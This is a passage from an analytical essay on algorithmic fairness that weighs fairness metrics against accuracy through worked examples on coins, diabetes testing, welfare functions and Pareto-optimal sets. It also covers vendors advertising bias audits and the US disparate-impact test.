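The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can't rank their values in the abstract, because how much they care about speed or accuracy depends on what they would have to give up. He thought they discover their priorities by comparing particular policies. Narayanan thinks this is a serious problem for algorithms, which need explicit goals before anyone can build them. Lindblom's argument is a good reason not to fix the weights before seeing any options. But the agency can choose between realistic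 options first, work out the weights its choices imply, and check whether it accepts those weights in other cases.

### What does a fairness gap measure?

Putting a weight on a gap in error rates makes sense only if a narrower gap is better. Hellman treats unequal error rates as a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may reflect earlier bias or the algorithm may compound an earlier injustice. The remedy she finds most promising is to make the algorithm more accurate, if necessary by using race to select which other facts it relies on. For example, housing instability might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones.

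The philosopher Brian Hedden went further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), which Champion lists among the works that treat only calibration as relevant to fairness. Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin with its true chance of landing heads printed on it. They are in two rooms, and an algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose coin has a chance above one half. No algorithm could predict better from the labels, and the room plays no part in the prediction, so nobody seems to be treated unfairly. But suppose the rooms contain these coins:

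| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a chance of .75, 8 with .125 | 10 with a chance of .60, 10 with .40 |
| Base rate | .50 | .50 |
| Selection rate | .60 | .50 |
| True positive rate | .90 | .60 |
| False positive rate | .30 | .40 |
| Precision | .75 | .60 |

All four gaps are above zero on average, even though the base rates are equal. The agency could close the true positive gap by ignoring a randomly chosen 4 of the 12 predictions of heads in room 1. Expected accuracy would fall from .70 to .65, and nobody in room 2 would benefit. The change would still improve the overall score if losing one point of accuracy counted for less than closing six points of the gap.

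*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* similarly reports that even when two fairness measures are compatible, meeting both in practice can require worse predictions for one group with no benefit to the other.

Hedden's example is a strong argument that fairness does not require equal error rates, but a weaker argument for ignoring them. In the example, the coins' labels are exact and nobody was wronged by being put in room 2. But a bank may know less about applicants from one group because it refused to lend to their parents, and its predictions for them will then be closer to one half, like the coins in room 2. The gaps in error rates would look the same in both cases, so we could tell the cases apart only by knowing their history.

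If a gap is evidence of unfairness, its weight should depend on both how likely it is to reflect an injustice and how bad that injustice would be. For example, .20 of A's selection gap of .25 would remain even if its predictions were perfect. We can learn little about A from that part, though we may learn something about the society that produced the base rates. So the agency can't take a weight that suits one use of an algorithm and apply it to another.

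### Scores built from consequences

The agency could instead score the algorithm by what happens to people. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that forcing error rates to be equal can hurt members of every group, because groups with different distributions of risk will have different error rates even when the algorithm estimates each person's risk correctly.

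Suppose a clinic has to decide whom to test for diabetes. Finding a case has a benefit of 5 units, and each test has a harm of 1 unit from the time and discomfort involved. Testing someone with a 50% risk then has an average net benefit of 1.5, and testing someone with a 10% risk has an average net benefit of −0.5. Groups 1 and 2 each have 200 people at 10% risk, but group 1 has 140 people at 50% risk and group 2 has 40.

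| Whom the clinic tests | False positive rates (groups 1 and 2) | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 50% risk | .28 and .10 | **210** | **60** |
| The same, plus 40 low-risk people in group 2 | .28 and .28 | 210 | 40 |
| Only 50 of the high-risk people in group 1, and all 40 in group 2 | .10 and .10 | 75 | 60 |
| 95 high-risk people in group 1; all 40 in group 2, plus 20 low-risk people there | .19 and .19 | 142.5 | 50 |

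The first policy is best for both groups. The clinic can equalise the false positive rates by testing people who would be better off without a test or by turning away people who need one. Doing some of each leaves both groups worse off. The second policy would still score higher than the first if the score subtracted more than about 1.1 units of benefit for each point of gap.

In the expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to cases where people disagree about goals. Their example is a college that wants both well-prepared students and a diverse class. They show that many fairness definitions typically lead to a policy that is worse for both goals than another available policy. One definition requires the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. They recommend that the college decide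 how much it values preparation and diversity, then design its admissions policy accordingly. Some legislators have nonetheless favored a simpler rule. A 2019 Idaho bill would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups, but it never passed.

The diabetes case is unusually favourable to this argument because accurate testing benefits the person tested. In a criminal court, detention harms the person flagged and is supposed to protect someone else, so even with perfect risk estimates, the court must still decide how much harm to one person is acceptable for the safety of others. The argument also depends on the risk estimates being accurate for both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data can distort these estimates and know of no easy solution.

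Newer proposals measure benefit directly. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) proposes maximising the average gain that users receive from correct predictions, since some users gain much more than others. Users could exaggerate their gains, so the method includes an auction designed to make honest reports worthwhile. If users bid with money, though, their bids will also depend on what they can afford.

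In the running example, A gets the highest such score if every correct prediction is worth the same, because it is right about more people in each group than B or C. But if a flag leads to medical treatment, and people in group 2 find it harder to get treatment elsewhere, a correct flag in that group may be worth more. C correctly flags 110 people in group 2, while A flags only 90, so C overtakes A once a correct flag in group 2 is worth more than 3.75 times as much as any other correct prediction. The agency no longer needs a weight for the selection gap, but it does need to know whether a correct flag in group 2 is worth 3 or 4 times as much as other correct predictions.

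It also has to specify how much priority to give people who are badly off. *When to Ask a Question (2026)*, a study of generative AI tools, uses a family of welfare functions in which a single parameter, γ, sets the aversion to inequality. At γ = 0 the function adds up everyone's utility, at γ = 1 it multiplies the utilities, and at γ = ∞ only the worst-off person counts. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of .90 and .40, and another gives them .65 and .60. The first has the higher sum (1.30 against 1.25), but the second has the higher product (.39 against .36). The ranking changes at a γ of about .5, so choosing γ means choosing how much weight to give equality.

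Technical convenience can also influence this choice. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation (2026)* adds up people's welfare, although it acknowledges that a sum ignores how welfare is distributed. It uses a sum partly because its privacy method limits how much one person's data can affect the result, and with a product or a minimum, a single person with zero welfare would bring the whole score down to zero.

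Welfare-based scores therefore still require weights, but the weights apply to outcomes for people instead of to fairness and accuracy measures. This change is worthwhile because people can discuss how bad a missed diagnosis is more easily than how bad a precision gap is. Welfare-based scores also give an algorithm that flags nobody no credit for treating everyone equally. To use them, the agency has to find out what happens to people after the prediction, which the four counts don't record.

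### Context and gaming

A prediction's effects often depend on the people who use it rather than on the algorithm. When Kentucky introduced risk assessments for defendants, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. White defendants therefore benefited more, although the research that Narayanan quotes found that the assessments were no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. Comparing the algorithm's error rates would not have revealed this difference in benefit.

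Narayanan concludes that fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including its officials, appeals and budget. Asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is, in effect, a category error. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, we could still ask whether courts should detain people for crimes they haven't committed, and whether defendants could challenge their scores.

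Andrew Selbst and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2019. They described a "framing trap", in which analysts study the algorithm without the people and institutions around it, and a "formalism trap", in which a formula replaces an idea of fairness that depends on procedure, context and argument. Kinney accepts their warnings about formal methods and cites them as a reason to leave the weights to deliberation. That answers only part of the criticism, because deliberation about weights begins after someone has chosen the measures.

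Companies can also use a score for marketing. According to Narayanan, companies that sell hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool, Retorio, gave the same applicant a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass a bias audit and still fail to predict job performance.

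Including accuracy in the score would help if someone other than the vendor measured it against actual job performance. The agency could also choose the test data and publish every component of the score. This would prevent the selective disclosure that the Indian standard allows, but vendors would still have a reason to improve whichever component was easiest.

Narayanan's argument leaves more room for explicit trade-offs than its title suggests. He wants agencies to state their goals in a form the public can read, and he calls for more cost–benefit analysis of things that researchers rarely measure, such as the cost of human oversight. An agency could follow this advice by scoring complete arrangements, for example A with a quick appeal against C without one. But a score can compare only the options on the agency's list, so an agency that scored only A, B and C would miss the option of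 spending money on helping more people instead of on better predictions. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good by choosing that option.

### Is the trade-off real?

If the agency could find an algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate, it wouldn't need to weigh one against the other. Cofone (2025) argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* that there is no general trade-off, mainly because the labels used to measure accuracy are often wrong. For example, an employer wants to know who will do a job well, but may train its algorithm on its past hiring decisions. Accuracy then means agreement with those decisions, including the biased ones.

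Suppose A, B and C recommend job applicants, and 60 people in group 2 who were labeled negative would have done the job well. If C recommended all 60 and A recommended only 20, then C's true share correct is .810 and A's is .785. C is then ahead of A on both accuracy and the selection gap, so the bad labels caused the conflict between them on these two measures. C stays ahead on accuracy as long as A recommended no more than 32 of the 60.

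The agency would need outside evidence for a correction like this. If neither algorithm had recommended any of the 60, correcting the labels would leave each with 60 fewer correct predictions, and A would still be more accurate. Knowing that the labels are biased isn't enough to conclude that the algorithm with the smaller gap is more accurate.

Cofone accepts that a trade-off can exist under three conditions: the fairness definition doesn't incorporate accuracy, the label closely tracks what the user wants to predict, and the label is unbiased. The second and third are sensible, but the first is mistaken. Cofone says equalized odds can't conflict with accuracy because it is defined in terms of error rates. But it only requires those rates to be equal across groups, and equal rates can still be high. B meets it perfectly and makes 45 more errors than A, and an algorithm that flagged people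 at random would also meet it.

A better argument draws on Emily Black and colleagues, cited by Cofone, who hold that a prediction problem almost always has many equally accurate models and that these can differ considerably in how they treat groups. A developer who stops at the first accurate model may therefore accept a gap between groups that more searching would have narrowed without reducing accuracy.

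This is a good reason to keep looking before choosing. Suppose the agency finds a new algorithm with a share correct of .800 and a selection gap of .10. It is 4 points more accurate than B with the same gap, and few people would choose A over it for half a point of accuracy. But C has no selection gap and is 5 points less accurate than the new algorithm, so the agency still has to choose between the two. A trade-off always remains if the search ends with more than one Pareto-optimal algorithm and their results differ.

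### Publishing the measures or the Pareto-optimal set

Instead of calculating a single score, the agency could publish every measure and let readers weigh them. Readers would see all the results, but each party could quote the figure that suits it, as both sides could in the COMPAS dispute. The agency would also still have to choose an algorithm, and it may do so without stating how it weighed the measures.

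Publishing only the Pareto-optimal algorithms shortens the list without requiring any weights. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness (2026)*, a review, advises considering Pareto optimality where fairness conflicts with accuracy, privacy or other aims. The list shrinks less when there are more measures. With 20 algorithms and two unrelated measures, an average of 3.6 would be Pareto-optimal. With five unrelated measures, the average would be about 14, so the agency would eliminate only about six. Real measures are usually related, which can make the list shorter or longer.

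Champion, in a paper for the 2024 meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association, considers whether decision-makers should set their priorities before or after they see the available trade-offs. Setting them first seems justified if they know clearly what they want. If they don't, seeing the trade-offs can help them judge, which fits Lindblom's account of how officials discover their values. But seeing the trade-offs first also makes it easier to choose priorities that favour a preferred vendor. The agency could guard against that by publishing a range of acceptable exchange rates first and narrowing it after seeing the results.

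Champion also mentions "knee" solutions, points on the trade-off curve where a small further gain on one measure would require a large loss on another. Some researchers think these are the solutions most likely to interest people who have no stated preferences. The running example has no knee between accuracy and the selection gap, because the accuracy lost per point of gap closed falls from .3 points between A and B to .1 between B and C. Even when a curve does bend, how sharp the bend looks depends on the scales of the two axes, so picking the knee brings back the problem of normalisation.

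Champion suggests a moral reason to care about Pareto optimality, based on the argument by David Gray Grant and colleagues that decision-makers owe the people they judge proper consideration of the evidence. Someone refused a loan can reasonably object if the bank could have used a more accurate or fairer algorithm without making anything else worse. But this reasoning only rules out algorithms that are needlessly inaccurate or unfair, and it wouldn't help the agency choose among A, B and C.

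### Less discriminatory alternatives in law

One test in US discrimination law compares alternatives without a complete set of weights. It grew out of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). As Corbett-Davies and Goel explain, the company had required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded most Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with the job and ruled the requirement illegal regardless of the company's motives. The rule, known as disparate impact, prohibits only unjustified disparities, so an employer can defend a practice that the job requires. The employee can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have served the employer's purpose. Cofone notes that courts and agencies have required such alternatives to be equally or comparably effective.

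For A, B and C, the result depends on what "comparably" means and on which algorithm the employer already uses. Suppose an employer uses A to pick applicants, and a court accepts alternatives that are up to 5 points less accurate. B qualifies because it is 4.5 points less accurate and has a smaller selection gap. C doesn't qualify because it is 5.5 points less accurate. But an employer that had started with B could have to switch to C, which is only 1 point less accurate than B and has no selection gap.

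The test still has practical advantages. It compares real options, can account for the employer's needs, and doesn't require anyone to agree on an exact exchange rate between fairness and accuracy. It could also encourage employers to search for less discriminatory models. Cofone quotes Black and colleagues as saying that finding the least discriminatory model is difficult, but that with some effort an employer will almost certainly find one that is less discriminatory than the first.

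Federal support for the test has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step could repeal the employment version of the test, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Employees can still enforce that version through their own lawsuits.
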